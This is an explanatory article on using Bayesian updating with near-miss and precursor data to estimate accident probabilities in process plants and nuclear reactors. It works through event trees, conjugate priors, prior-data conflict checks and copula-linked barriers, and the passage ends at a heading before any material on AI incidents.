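# Bayesian updating of accident probabilities from near-misses and precursors in process plants, and its possible use for AI incidents

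## What is an accident precursor, and what does a plant update when one occurs?

An accident precursor is an event that would have been part of an accident if more had gone wrong. Examples in a refinery or chemical plant include a valve that sticks, a surge of liquid that an operator catches in time, and a small leak that doesn't ignite. Risk analysts, first in nuclear power and later in the process industries (refining, chemicals, oil and gas), use precursors to estimate the probability of very rare accidents. They start with an initial estimate and use Bayes' rule to revise it as the plant produces new data.

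Plants need precursors because major accidents are too rare to estimate their rate from accident counts alone. Suppose a plant has run for 20 years without a major accident. If the true rate is one in 10,000 years, the chance of such a record is 99.8 percent. If the rate is a hundred times higher, at one in 100 years, the chance is still 82 percent. The record therefore does little to distinguish a very safe plant from a dangerous one. To exclude rates above one in 10,000 years with 95 percent confidence, the owner would need about 30,000 years without an accident. But the plant may have logged hundreds of precursors in its 20 years.

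### A small event tree

Analysts use an event tree to connect those precursors to the accident. Kalantarnia's master's thesis, *Dynamic Risk Assessment Using Accident Precursor Data and Bayesian Theory* (Memorial University of Newfoundland, 2009), gives the general form. The tree starts from an initiating event, the first departure from normal operation. It splits into a success branch and a failure branch at each safety barrier, which is equipment or a human action that should stop the initiating event from becoming an accident. Each path finishes in an end state, and the analyst finds its frequency by multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probability of each branch along the path.

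In a hypothetical example, a vessel receives too much liquid ten times a year. Each time, an inlet valve should close to stop the flow, and a drain valve should open to remove the excess. The inlet valve fails on one demand in 100, and the drain valve on one in 1,000.

| End state | Inlet valve | Drain valve | Multiplication | Per year | Expected in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief upset | closes | opens | 10 × 0.99 × 0.999 | 9.8901 | 198 |
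| 2. Vessel stays too full, operators stop the unit | closes | fails | 10 × 0.99 × 0.001 | 0.0099 | 0.2 |
| 3. Surplus runs to the drain, operators stop the unit | fails | opens | 10 × 0.01 × 0.999 | 0.0999 | 2 |
| 4. Overflow and fire | fails | fails | 10 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The last row is the accident, at one in 10,000 years. That rate is too low to measure at a single plant, but the three numbers used to calculate it are much larger, and the plant collects evidence on all of them. In *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), a National Academy of Engineering committee treated this as decomposition, the forecasting practice of splitting a hard estimate into easier ones. Decomposition usually improves judgement where uncertainty is high, partly because errors in one piece may offset errors in another. But the committee acknowledged that the analyst may be wrong about which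 further failures would have turned a given precursor into an accident.

### What each near-miss reveals

Definitions of "near-miss" vary. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), an appendix to the same report, defines it as an accident that needed only one more event to be complete. By this definition, only end states 2 and 3 qualify. Oktem, Seider and colleagues (2013), writing for chemical engineers, apply the word to any abnormal event that safety systems stop before it does damage, which also includes end state 1. The wider definition suits updating better, because a barrier's successes are evidence too. "Precursor" is wider still, since it also covers incidents that do minor harm.

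Chance, like a barrier, can prevent an accident. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, recalls a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s while the workers who might have been hurt were at lunch. An analyst should not count their absence as a success for any barrier. To include it, the tree needs a separate fork for whether people are near the pipe, with a probability that depends on working hours.

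In the vessel example, every upset tests both valves. End state 1 adds a success to each valve's record. End state 2 adds a success for the inlet valve and a failure for the drain valve, and end state 3 does the reverse. After 20 typical years, the plant would have recorded about 200 demands on each valve, with two failures of the inlet valve and none of the drain valve.

That record tests the inlet valve fairly well and the drain valve less well. If the drain valve failed once in 100 demands on average, the probability of 200 straight successes would be only 13 percent, so the record is evidence against a failure rate that high. It cannot distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, because 200 straight successes would be likely at either rate.

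A less obvious but more important gap is that the accident requires the drain valve to fail when the inlet valve has already failed, and the plant has seen that situation only twice. Kalantarnia's tree allows the second barrier's failure probability to depend on whether the first barrier failed, but the table uses 0.001 in both cases, which assumes that the valves fail independently. If both valves relied on one power supply, the drain valve might fail in one of every ten cases where the inlet valve had failed. The accident rate would then be one in 100 years, and the 20-year record would probably look the same. In a plant with three or more barriers, precursors can expose such a link because, as the National Academy of Engineering committee pointed out, joint failures will occur more often than independence predicts.

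Real data also show fewer events reaching each successive barrier. Oktem and colleagues analysed one key variable of a catalytic cracking unit (which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels) at a large refinery. Over 13 equal periods, the variable left its normal range an average of 142 times per period, and no accident occurred. They estimated that the operators' first response failed 7.4 percent of the time, their second, more drastic response 85 percent, and an automatic override controller 1.7 percent. Multiplying these rates implies that only about two of some 1,850 abnormal events reached the last barrier, the emergency shutdown system.

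For that system the team had to rely on expert opinion. They estimated one accident in about 31 periods, or one in 4,762 abnormal events, and attributed the wide uncertainty in this estimate to the shutdown system. Their published averages imply that shutdown would fail about one time in five, which seems to reflect missing data more than the equipment's actual reliability. The 85 percent figure, which gave the refinery something specific to repair, is much better supported because well over a hundred events tested the second response.

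All these estimates need a denominator, called exposure, which is the operating time or number of demands over which the events were counted. For an initiating event, exposure is operating time. Kalantarnia's test case, drawn from American pressurised water reactors in 1993, had two losses of outside power in 37.9 reactor-years. For a barrier, exposure is the number of demands, which is often recorded less well than the number of failures. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts in the first American study of nuclear precursors had to estimate how many times tests and real events had called on each safety function.

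The number of precursors a plant collects also depends on its reporting threshold. A plant with a high threshold may miss significant events that nobody foresaw, while one with a low threshold may get too many false alarms to handle. Corcoran gives a rule of thumb that events become about ten times as common with each step down in severity, from accidents to near-misses to lesser lapses, but describes it as anecdotal. In the vessel example, the ratio varies widely from step to step because it depends on how reliable each barrier is.

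### Fault trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs forward from the initiating event, while a fault tree runs backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it, joined by AND and OR gates. The inlet valve might fail to close because it sticks or because both of its level sensors fail. If the valve sticks on 0.75 percent of demands, each sensor fails on 5 percent, and all three failures are independent, then both sensors fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of demands. Adding the two routes and subtracting the small chance that both occur at once gives almost exactly the 1 percent in the table. So a failed sensor is useful evidence about the valve's failure probability even if the other sensor worked and the valve closed.

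A bow-tie diagram places a critical event in the center, with its fault tree on the left and the event tree of its possible consequences on the right. *Overview on Dynamic Approaches to Risk Management in Process Facilities* (Villa, Paltrinieri and Cozzani, 2015) includes one for an offshore oil system in which sand wears away the pipework. The critical event is damage to the material. Its causes include excessive sand and a corrosive environment, and its worst consequence is a loss of containment.

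### Why the conventional estimate stays fixed

Engineers drew these trees long before they began updating them. In a conventional quantitative risk assessment, the team identifies what could go wrong, estimates how probable it is and how much harm it would do, and multiplies the two estimates. If the result exceeds the permitted limit, the designers change the plant and the team recalculates until the result falls below the limit. The procedure has no step for revising the failure probabilities chosen before start-up if a near-miss occurs years later, when equipment has aged and people have changed how they run the unit. A company could repeat the whole study, but the procedure does not require it.

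The starting figures can also be poor. Analysts often take them from industry-wide databases of equipment failures, and Oktem and colleagues cite a European study of an ammonia store in which the risk estimates varied widely with the choice of database. They compare the static figure to a city's annual flood probability of under 1 percent, which may be accurate as a long-run average but did not reflect the danger in October 2012, as Hurricane Sandy approached the American coast.

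Nuclear engineers worked on this problem before chemical engineers did. In 1978, a panel reviewing the first full risk study of commercial reactors advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to analyse precursors as they occurred. The commission began a programme to do so in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980), in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, then showed how to start from general failure data in the literature, update them with one plant's own records using Bayes' theorem, and use the result in that plant's risk study. Villa and colleagues credit a 2006 paper by Meel and Seider with the first exhaustive dynamic method for chemical process systems, which estimated the changing probabilities of accident sequences from incidents and near-misses. Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt built on that method in *Dynamic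 risk assessment using failure assessment and Bayesian theory* (2009).

### The five steps of dynamic risk analysis

Dynamic risk analysis updates probabilities as the plant produces data. Kalantarnia divides it into five steps, which the inlet valve can illustrate.

1. Scenario. The team chooses an initiating event, lists the barriers and draws the event tree.
2. Prior. For each barrier the team writes down what it believes about the failure probability before seeing the new data. The prior is a distribution, a spread of possible values with a weight on each, and it comes from design data and expert judgement. For the inlet valve it might centre on one failure in 100.
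3. Likelihood. The plant's records now come in. Say the inlet valve has failed six times in 200 demands, where the tree predicted two. The likelihood is the probability of that record for each possible value of the failure probability: about 1 percent if the valve truly fails once in 100 demands, and about 16 percent if it fails three times in 100.
4. Posterior. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the weights sum to one. The posterior is the revised distribution, and here it shifts towards the higher failure rate. The analyst puts its mean back on the branch and multiplies through the tree again.
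5. Consequence. The team gives each end state a cost and multiplies it by the new probability. Kalantarnia uses a severity scale, drawn up with a large oil and gas company's loss-prevention group, that puts a single death in the band from $1 million to $10 million.

A plant uses precursors to update the rate of initiating events and the failure probabilities of the barriers, which changes the probability of every end state. The update doesn't change the costs in step 5 or the shape of the tree, so the team has to return to step 1 if a precursor follows a path that isn't in the tree. Using only the mean in step 4 hides how uncertain a barrier's failure probability is. Oktem and colleagues kept the full distributions, so they could see that they were least certain about the shutdown system.

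The prior is the most disputed part of the method. Roy, Srivastava and Sinha (2014), in *Risk and reliability assessment in chemical process industries using Bayesian methods*, explain why priors appeal to an industry that lacks data on many variables and must often rely on expert opinion, but they also report critics' objection that the results are overconfident. This danger is modest for the inlet valve, because 200 demands will correct a poor prior. The drain valve has only two demands in 20 years following an inlet failure, so its posterior will stay close to the prior.

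Six failures of the inlet valve would therefore raise the estimated accident rate even if no accident had happened. If the team ignored its prior and used the raw failure rate of three in 100, the estimated accident rate would triple to one in about 3,300 years. Including the prior would give an estimate between that and the original one in 10,000 years, depending on how many observations the prior is equivalent to.

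## How does a count of failures change an estimated probability?

An analyst can combine a prior with a plant's record by simple addition for two common kinds of data: counts of failures per demand, as for the inlet valve, and counts of events per year.

### Failures per demand

Let p be the probability that a barrier fails when something calls on it. If p stays constant and the demands are independent, the probability of x failures in n demands follows the binomial distribution:

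C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

C(n, x) is the number of orders in which x failures could fall among n demands. For the prior, analysts usually choose a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose height is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The analyst picks the positive numbers a and b, and the mean of the curve is a/(a + b). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions. C(n, x) doesn't contain p, so it disappears in the rescaling, and the exponents add up to give

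p^(a + x − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − x − 1)

The posterior is another beta distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n − x in place of b, so its mean is (a + x)/(a + b + n). Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here.

In effect, a is the number of failures already seen and b is the number of successes. Their sum is the prior weight, measured in demands. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, with weight a + b, and the observed failure rate, with weight n.

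If the team gives its 1 percent estimate for the inlet valve the same weight as 100 observed demands, the prior is Beta(1, 99). After six failures in 200 demands, the posterior mean is 7/300, or 2.3 percent. With the drain valve left at one failure in 1,000, the estimated accident rate rises from one in 10,000 years to one in about 4,300. If the team instead gives the 1 percent the weight of 1,000 demands, the prior is Beta(10, 990). The same six failures then raise the posterior mean to 16/1,200, or 1.3 percent, and the accident rate to one in 7,500 years.

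The formula also works for a barrier that has never failed. The drain valve's raw failure rate is zero in 200 demands, which would imply that the overflow is impossible. With a prior of Beta(1, 999), the valve's estimated failure probability falls only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,200.

### Events per year

Initiating events have a rate, λ, and the exposure is a length of time, T. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of x events:

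(λT)^x × e^(−λT) / x!

The conjugate prior is the gamma distribution, whose height is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood again adds the exponents, so the posterior is Gamma(a + x, b + T), with mean (a + x)/(b + T). The prior is equivalent to a events in b years, so its weight is b years. Some authors use the scale, 1/b, as the gamma distribution's second parameter instead of b, and confusing the two can cause serious errors in the estimate.

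Analysts divide the number of failures by demands if the failure can show only when the equipment is called on, and by years if it can happen at any time. A fault in the inlet valve shows only when an upset calls on the valve. If upsets doubled one year, the valve would fail about twice as often that year while being just as reliable, and an analyst who divided by years would wrongly conclude that it had deteriorated. Upsets and leaks can start at any moment, so they are counted per year.

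Kelly and Smith (2009) use both kinds of count in one example in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When a plant loses its outside power supply, its emergency diesel generators must start and then keep running.

| Quantity | Prior | Prior mean | Record | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | Gamma(1.58, 43.96 years) | 0.036 per year | 1 in 9.2 years | 0.049 per year |
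| Generator fails to start | Beta(0.957, 190) | 0.0050 per demand | 1 in 75 demands | 0.0074 per demand |
| Generator stops while running | Gamma(1.32, 1,137 hours) | 0.0012 per hour | 0 in 146 hours | 0.0010 per hour |

The plant lost outside power at three times the rate the prior implied, but the estimate rose by only about a third because the prior counted as much as 44 years of data and the plant's record covered only nine.

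Standby equipment can fall between the two cases, because a pump may corrode while idle. In *A Bayesian Method for Estimating Potential Impact of Increase in STI*, Cofre-Martel, Rochon and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of testing such equipment less often at nuclear plants. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, the probability that the equipment will fail if needed at the end of a test interval of length T is 1 − e^(−λT). At 0.05 faults a year, that is 1.2 percent after three months and 4.9 percent after a year. A failure probability per demand estimated at a plant that tests quarterly would therefore be too low for a plant that tests annually.

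### Two precursors that lowered an estimate

In *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) developed a Bayesian method that uses the precursors the US regulator collects to estimate the frequency of reactor core damage. Kalantarnia reworked their 1993 case, in which pressurised water reactors lost outside power twice in 37.9 reactor-years.

The prior had a = 0.5 and a scale of 0.2, so b was 5 reactor-years and the mean was 0.10 losses a year. The update is

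(0.5 + 2)/(5 + 37.9) = 2.5/42.9 = 0.058 a year

The estimated rate thus fell by more than 40 percent, because the reactors had only two precursors in that time, when 3.8 losses of power were expected at the prior mean. Four losses would have raised the estimate. The prior contributed only five of the 42.9 reactor-years, so the result is close to the raw rate of 0.053.

The emergency power supply worked in the same two events, but its estimated failure probability fell only from 0.00228 to 0.00226, because its prior carried as much weight as nearly 218 demands.

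### Forecasting the next count

An analyst who knew λ exactly would forecast the number of events in the next t years with a Poisson distribution. Since λ is uncertain, the analyst averages the Poisson forecasts over the posterior, giving each value of λ its posterior weight. If A = a + x and B = b + T, the average is a negative binomial distribution. The probability of y events is

Γ(A + y) / (Γ(A) × y!) × (B/(B + t))^A × (t/(B + t))^y

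where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The mean is t × A/B, the length of the period times the posterior mean rate. The variance is larger than the mean by a factor of 1 + t/B, whereas a Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean.

For another 37.9 reactor-years, the forecast averages 2.2 losses of power, with a 21 percent probability of none and a 13 percent probability of five or more. A Poisson forecast with the rate fixed at 0.058 would put these probabilities at 11 and 7 percent. An analyst who ignored the uncertainty in the rate would therefore underestimate the chance of both no losses and five or more.

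Kalantarnia takes this forecast from Meel and Seider and reports a mean of 2.08 for the next year, which is close to 2.2 only by coincidence. The mean is calculated as 2.5/1.2, with the scale of 0.2 treated as a prior weight of 0.2 years and all of the reactors' 1993 experience treated as one year. In the thesis, Kalantarnia counts the rounded forecast of two as a success because it matches the two reported events, but those events were used to make the forecast, so the match doesn't test its accuracy.

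### A counting slip

A beta update needs the numbers of successes and failures, but plant records often list demands and failures. The thesis confuses successes with demands when it updates the probability that a relief valve in the same reactors doesn't have to open after a loss of power. The prior for this probability is Beta(10.56, 0.44), which has a mean of 0.96.

In 1993 the valve stayed shut in one of the two losses of power and had to open in the other, so the correct posterior is Beta(11.56, 1.44). Its mean is 11.56/13, or 0.889, the value the thesis lists from the original paper. Kalantarnia's worked calculation adds both losses of power to the second number, although one of them is already counted in the first. This counts two events as three observations and gives a mean of 11.56/14, or 0.826.

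The slip lowers the estimate for the tree's largest core-damage sequence by only about 7 percent. It would distort the estimate more for a barrier that fails often. For example, a controller with a prior of Beta(10, 390) and 131 failures in 280 demands should have an updated failure probability of 0.207, but the slip would make it 0.174.

### An offshore separator

That controller is part of Kalantarnia's next case, an offshore platform's vessel for separating crude oil and gas. The initiating event is excess flow through the inlet, and the tree has ten barriers. The worst end state is a release followed by an explosion and fire. The thesis records 280 precursors over five years, none of which ended in a release. It attributes these counts to "safety expert feedback", so they are better evidence of how the arithmetic works than of how any separator performs.

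| Barrier | Prior | Prior weight (demands) | Failures / demands | Prior mean | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow controller | Beta(10, 390) | 400 | 131 / 280 | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| Safety relief valve | Beta(80, 53253) | 53,333 | 84 / 119 | 0.0015 | 0.0031 |
| Emergency shutdown | Beta(2, 8) | 10 | 0 / 43 | 0.20 | 0.038 |

Each year, Kalantarnia updated the estimates by adding all the failures and successes recorded so far to the original prior. Using each year's posterior as the next year's prior, and adding only the new year's counts, would give the same answers. The controller's estimated failure probability rose from 0.025 to 0.086 after the first year, then to 0.128, 0.162, 0.190 and 0.207 over the next four.

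The probability that an excess flow would end in a release rose from about one in 630 million to one in 87,000. A release requires several barriers to fail together, so moderate increases in their failure probabilities multiply into a very large increase. The improvement in the shutdown system offset only part of it.

The relief valve's result is the strangest. The valve failed in 71 percent of demands, but its estimated failure probability only doubled, to about 0.3 percent. Its prior carries as much weight as 53,333 demands, which a valve tested once a month would take more than 4,000 years to produce. If Kalantarnia had used the valve's raw failure rate and kept the other barriers' estimates unchanged, the probability of a release would have been about six times higher.

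### When the prior and the data conflict

Youngblood (2016), in *Bayesian analysis approaches to risk modeling*, a talk to a working group of the American pipeline regulator, warned that a Bayesian calculation gives an answer whether or not its assumptions hold. The calculation therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with the relief valve. Analysts need a separate test for prior-data conflict, which occurs when the data would be very surprising if the prior were right.

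One such test is a prior predictive check. The analyst averages the binomial distribution over the prior, just as the forecast above averages the Poisson distribution over the posterior, and so finds how probable each count was before the data came in. With B standing for the beta function, which rescales a beta curve so that its area is one, the probability of x failures in n demands is

C(n, x) × B(a + x, b + n − x) / B(a, b)

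The relief valve's prior implies an expected 0.18 failures in 119 demands. The probability of three or more failures is about one in 1,200, and the probability of 84 is effectively zero. The shutdown system's record of no failures was mildly surprising, with a probability of 2.7 percent.

The flow controller also fails the check, although its estimate moved a long way. Its prior mean of 0.025 implied seven failures in 280 demands, but the record has 131, a rate of 0.47. The update averaged these two incompatible rates, and about 90 percent of the posterior's weight now lies between 0.18 and 0.23, a narrow range that neither the prior nor the data supports.

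*Improved Bayesian Update Method for Components Failure Rates*, by Ayoub, Ariu and Nusbaumer, describes a simpler check in the software used at Leibstadt, a Swiss nuclear plant. The program warns the user if the posterior mean falls outside the range from the prior's 5th to its 95th percentile. It would flag the relief valve, whose prior range is roughly 0.0012 to 0.0018. But the posterior mean hardly moves when the prior carries a lot of weight, so the check is weak where conflict between the prior and the data matters most. Five failures in 119 demands would have a probability of about one in a million under the valve's prior, yet they would leave the posterior mean at 0.0016, inside the range. The warning would not appear until about the 16th failure.

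When a check finds a conflict between the prior and the data, the analyst should first ask whether both describe the same thing. A sensible operator would not keep a relief valve that failed seven times in ten, so the counts are suspect. The log may include demands that the valve was never meant to meet, or the prior may come from a different type of valve. Youngblood adds that performance may have declined since someone chose the prior. In that case, the analyst should not add the old and new demands together.

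If the data still look sound after that scrutiny, the analyst can weaken the prior by keeping its mean and reducing its weight. For the relief valve, the estimated probability depends almost entirely on this choice.

| Prior weight (demands) | Posterior mean after 84 failures in 119 demands |
|---|---|
| 53,333 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.65 |

An analyst who weakens the prior after seeing the data could reach almost any answer in the table. A mixture prior avoids this problem by allowing for degraded performance before the data are seen. Youngblood's version combines a distribution for good performance, weighted 99 percent, with one for degraded performance, weighted 1 percent. Each failure then changes the weights as well as the two distributions.

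Suppose there were a 99 percent chance that the relief valve followed its original prior and a 1 percent chance that it was degraded, in which case every failure probability from 0 to 1 would be equally likely. With one failure or none in 119 demands, the estimated failure probability would stay close to the original 0.0015. Three failures would raise the chance that the valve was degraded to about 10 percent, four to 70 percent, and five to over 98 percent. After 84 failures, the original prior would have no practical influence, and the posterior mean would be 0.70.

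The mixture still depends on a judgement, since a smaller initial weight on degraded performance means it takes more failures to overturn the prior. In another of Youngblood's examples, the analyst must decide whether to rate equipment green (performing acceptably) or white (needing attention). White becomes the better choice at 11 failures under one prior and at six under another.

### Why zero is permanent

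A heavily weighted prior slows learning, but later data can still change the estimate. If the data have a likelihood of zero under some hypothesis, however, its posterior probability is zero, and no later data can raise it because each update only multiplies it by some factor.

Suppose an analyst thinks a valve is equally likely to be sound or worn, and assumes that a sound valve never fails and a worn one fails once in 100 demands. One logged failure has a likelihood of zero for a sound valve, so the analyst must conclude that the valve is worn. If the entry was a clerical error, even a million later successes can't correct that conclusion. If the analyst had instead assumed that a sound valve fails once in 100,000 demands, the logged failure would still have favoured a worn valve by 1,000 to one, but 1,000 subsequent successes would have shifted the odds to about 23 to one in favour of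 a sound valve.

A prior probability of zero has the same effect. The reactor tree in Kalantarnia's thesis assigns a fixed probability of zero to the relief valve failing to open when operators need it for emergency cooling. The core-damage sequence that includes this failure therefore keeps a probability of zero, however many stuck valves are observed. Beta and gamma priors with positive parameters avoid the problem because they give some weight to every value between their limits.

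An explanation the analyst never thought of also effectively has a prior of zero. Youngblood borrows an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which someone guesses every hidden card correctly. If chance and extrasensory perception are the only hypotheses, enough correct guesses will make extrasensory perception the more probable one. Jaynes adds deception as a third hypothesis, and it becomes much more probable than extrasensory perception. For the separator's relief valve, the missing hypothesis may be that the log is wrong.

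### When simulation replaces the formulas

The addition rules work only for certain pairs of prior and likelihood. Ayoub and colleagues list the combinations that nuclear analysts use. Beta, gamma and uniform priors have closed formulas, but normal and lognormal priors need numerical methods. In a lognormal prior, the logarithm of the failure rate follows a bell curve. Kelly and Smith explain that generic databases often use lognormal priors, and that they suit experts who can estimate a rate only to the nearest power of ten.

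The integral in the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which makes the posterior's total weight equal one, can be hard to compute accurately. When Ayoub and colleagues used a standard MATLAB routine, small changes in the prior mean sometimes made the posterior mean jump. They solved this by first locating the posterior's peak and then concentrating the calculation around it.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the integral. In a common version, the computer starts at some value of p, proposes a random step to another, and compares the product of prior and likelihood at the two values. If the product is larger at the new value, the computer moves there. If it is half as large, the computer moves with a probability of one half, and otherwise stays where it is. The integral in the denominator is the same at both values, so it cancels. After enough steps, the computer visits each region of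 values in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited values approximate the posterior distribution.

Kelly and Smith use simulation to estimate the probability that a standby pump fails to start. The prior is lognormal with a mean of 0.003 and an error factor of 10, so the 95th percentile is ten times the median. The pump then starts on all 36 demands. They discard the first 1,000 draws from the simulation, which may still depend on the starting value, and take 100,000 more. The posterior mean is 0.0022, with a 90 percent interval from 0.00011 to 0.0079, and direct numerical integration gives the same mean.

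Simulation also makes it easier to include evidence that isn't a simple count of failures. In their study of test intervals, Cofre-Martel and colleagues started with three recorded pump failures and asked whether other tests would have ended in failure if they had been run later. They gave one test with unusual vibration a 70 percent chance of failure and two with low flow 50 percent each, which raised the count to 4.7. They invented these signs of wear to demonstrate the method. The average failure rate was 0.002 with a uniform prior between 0.0001 and 0.01, and 0.007 with a lognormal prior. The uniform prior also ruled out any rate above 0.01, no matter how many failures the plants later recorded.

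## How does the Meel–Seider method infer barrier failures from plant events?

The addition rules need a count of successes and failures for each barrier, but a plant's log often records only how each upset ended. In *Plant-Specific Dynamic Failure Assessment Using Bayesian Theory* (2006), Meel and Seider infer these counts from how the upsets ended. If an upset ended in an emergency shutdown, every barrier before the shutdown system must have failed.

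Meel and Seider test the method on an exothermic reactor, in which the reaction gives off heat. If the cooling can't keep up, the rising temperature speeds up the reaction, which then releases heat even faster and may run out of control. The barriers act in order, each only if the previous one has failed.

### Counting back from the end states

A hypothetical reactor with three barriers illustrates the conversion. When the temperature leaves its normal range, an operator tries to restore cooling. If that fails, a controller cuts the feed, and if the temperature still rises, an emergency system shuts the reactor down. In one year, the log lists 60 high-temperature events. The operator stopped 51 of them, the feed cut stopped eight, the shutdown system stopped one, and none became a runaway.

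All 60 events tested the operator, who failed in the nine that went further. Those nine tested the feed cut, which failed once. In general, a barrier's successes are the events that ended with it, and its failures are all the events that ended later in the sequence. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three failure probabilities, the likelihood of the year's log is proportional to

p₁⁹(1 − p₁)⁵¹ × p₂(1 − p₂)⁸ × (1 − p₃)

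Each factor contains only one barrier's probability. If the priors are independent beta distributions, the analyst can therefore update each barrier separately by adding its counts.

| Barrier | Prior | Failures / demands | Prior mean | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Beta(1, 9) | 9 / 60 | 0.10 | 0.143 |
| Feed cut | Beta(1, 19) | 1 / 9 | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| Shutdown | Beta(1, 99) | 0 / 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

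Multiplying the prior means gives an estimate of one runaway in every 20,000 high-temperature events. Multiplying the posterior means gives one in about 10,250, so the estimated probability nearly doubled over a year without a runaway.

The shutdown system, unlike the overfilled vessel's drain valve, faces a demand only after the earlier barriers have failed. Its record will therefore eventually reflect any weakness it shares with the feed cut, such as a common power supply, but this would take a long time at one demand a year.

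The conversion also requires each recorded ending to match a single path through the tree. Oktem and colleagues drew a tree in which an automatic system shuts the unit down or, if it fails, operators can do so by hand. If the log doesn't say which of them acted, the likelihood of a shutdown depends only on the product of their two failure probabilities, so the two probabilities can't be estimated separately from any number of shutdowns. In their refinery study, Oktem and colleagues treated automatic and manual shutdown as one system.

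The ordinary control system continuously keeps the process in its normal range, and its successes leave no alarm in the log. Oktem and colleagues therefore gave it a rate of abnormal events per period instead of a failure probability per demand.

### Forecasting upsets and grading the plant

Meel and Seider use the gamma prior and negative binomial forecast described above to predict the number of abnormal events in the next period. If the prior had almost no effect, the hypothetical reactor's 60 events would give a forecast of 60 for the next year. Multiplying this forecast by the runaway probability per event gives 0.006 expected runaways.

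The final step uses fuzzy logic to classify the plant's status. A plant can belong partly to two categories, perhaps 0.7 to "normal" and 0.3 to "deteriorating", and these degrees change gradually with the estimates. An ordinary classification needs sharp boundaries, so 59 upsets a year might count as normal and 60 as deteriorating. The degrees express how well each label fits, not how probable it is, and the analyst chooses the curves that define them. The status may help a manager read the results, but it adds no evidence to the posterior and can hide how uncertain the posterior is.

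### Why one failure is evidence about other barriers

The separate updates in the table assume that the operator's failures provide no information about the shutdown system. That is doubtful in a real plant, where the same maintenance crew and budget may serve both.

Suppose a barrier fails with probability 0.01 in a well-run plant and 0.30 in a badly run one, and an analyst thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the plant is well run. The barrier's average failure probability is

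0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039

Then the barrier fails once. Of the 0.039, the badly run plant contributes 0.030, so the probability that the plant is badly run rises from 10 percent to 77 percent. The failure probability of a second, similar barrier becomes

0.77 × 0.30 + 0.23 × 0.01 = 0.233

The second barrier's estimated failure probability has risen sixfold, although nobody has tested that barrier. Updating each barrier separately would have left the estimate at 0.039. If the first barrier had worked, that would have been weaker evidence, and the second barrier's estimate would have fallen only to 0.031.

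The same effect raises the probability that both barriers fail. Multiplying the separate averages gives 0.039 × 0.039, or 0.0015. The correct method is to multiply the barriers' failure probabilities within each kind of plant and then average the products, which gives 0.0091, six times as high. With three such barriers the ratio is about 45. The barriers in this example fail independently once the state of the plant is known, so the whole effect comes from the analyst's uncertainty about that state.

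The effect depends on how uncertain the analyst is. After 20 straight successes and then one failure, the second barrier's estimate would be only 0.011, because the successes would already have almost ruled out a badly run plant. That assumes the plant can't deteriorate in the meantime.

### What a copula does

Real plants aren't simply good or bad, and Meel and Seider used a more flexible link called a copula, which joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. Each barrier keeps its own distribution of possible failure probabilities, and the copula describes how the percentiles of those distributions move together. Ruppert's *Copulas* (2011) defines C(u, v) as the probability that the first quantity lies at or below percentile u of its distribution while the second lies at or below percentile v of its own. Khakzad and Khan instead chose a Bayesian network, which can represent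 the plant's condition as a separate variable.

This separation makes copulas practical to use with expert judgement. Clemen and Reilly (1999) designed the approach in *Correlations and copulas for decision and risk analysis* so that experts could assess each quantity on its own and then supply the correlations between pairs.

Meel and Seider took a form that Cuadras and Augé had published in 1981:

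C(u, v) = min(u, v)^θ × (uv)^(1 − θ)

The parameter θ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the formula reduces to uv, and the barriers are unrelated. At 1 it reduces to min(u, v), and both barriers are always at the same percentile, so if one is among the worst of its kind, the other is too. For values in between, it is as if each barrier had its own problem and both also shared one, and the worse of the two set each barrier's percentile. As θ rises, the shared problem is more often the worse one.

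Suppose each of two barriers has a failure probability between 0 and 10 percent, with all values equally likely, so the mean for each is 5 percent. If the first barrier fails once, its estimate rises to 6.7 percent whatever the value of θ, but the second barrier's estimate depends on θ.

| θ | Chance that both barriers are in their worst tenth | Second barrier's estimate after the first fails once |
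|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 6.7% |

The link is also stronger when barriers are in bad condition than when they are in good condition. At θ = 0.5, the chance that both barriers are in their worst tenth is 5.4 percent, against 3.2 percent for their best tenth. This would suit a plant where neglect harms every barrier at once but good care of one barrier is weaker evidence about the others.

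Yi and Bier (1998) applied copulas to precursor analysis eight years before Meel and Seider's paper. In *An Application of Copulas to Accident Precursor Analysis*, they argued that precursors are a rich source of evidence on how safety systems depend on one another, but that a Bayesian analysis can use this evidence only if it uses a joint prior for the systems. In one of their examples, a single system's failure probability generally differs between accident conditions and normal operation. A copula can link the two probabilities, so that a good record in routine tests is some evidence, but not proof, that the system would work in an accident.

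θ is the method's weak point because estimating it from data requires many cases that tested several barriers. Such cases are rare, which is why the method was needed. In practice, analysts choose θ largely by judgement, and the estimated probability of a joint failure can be sensitive to their choice.

### Forecasts from public incident records

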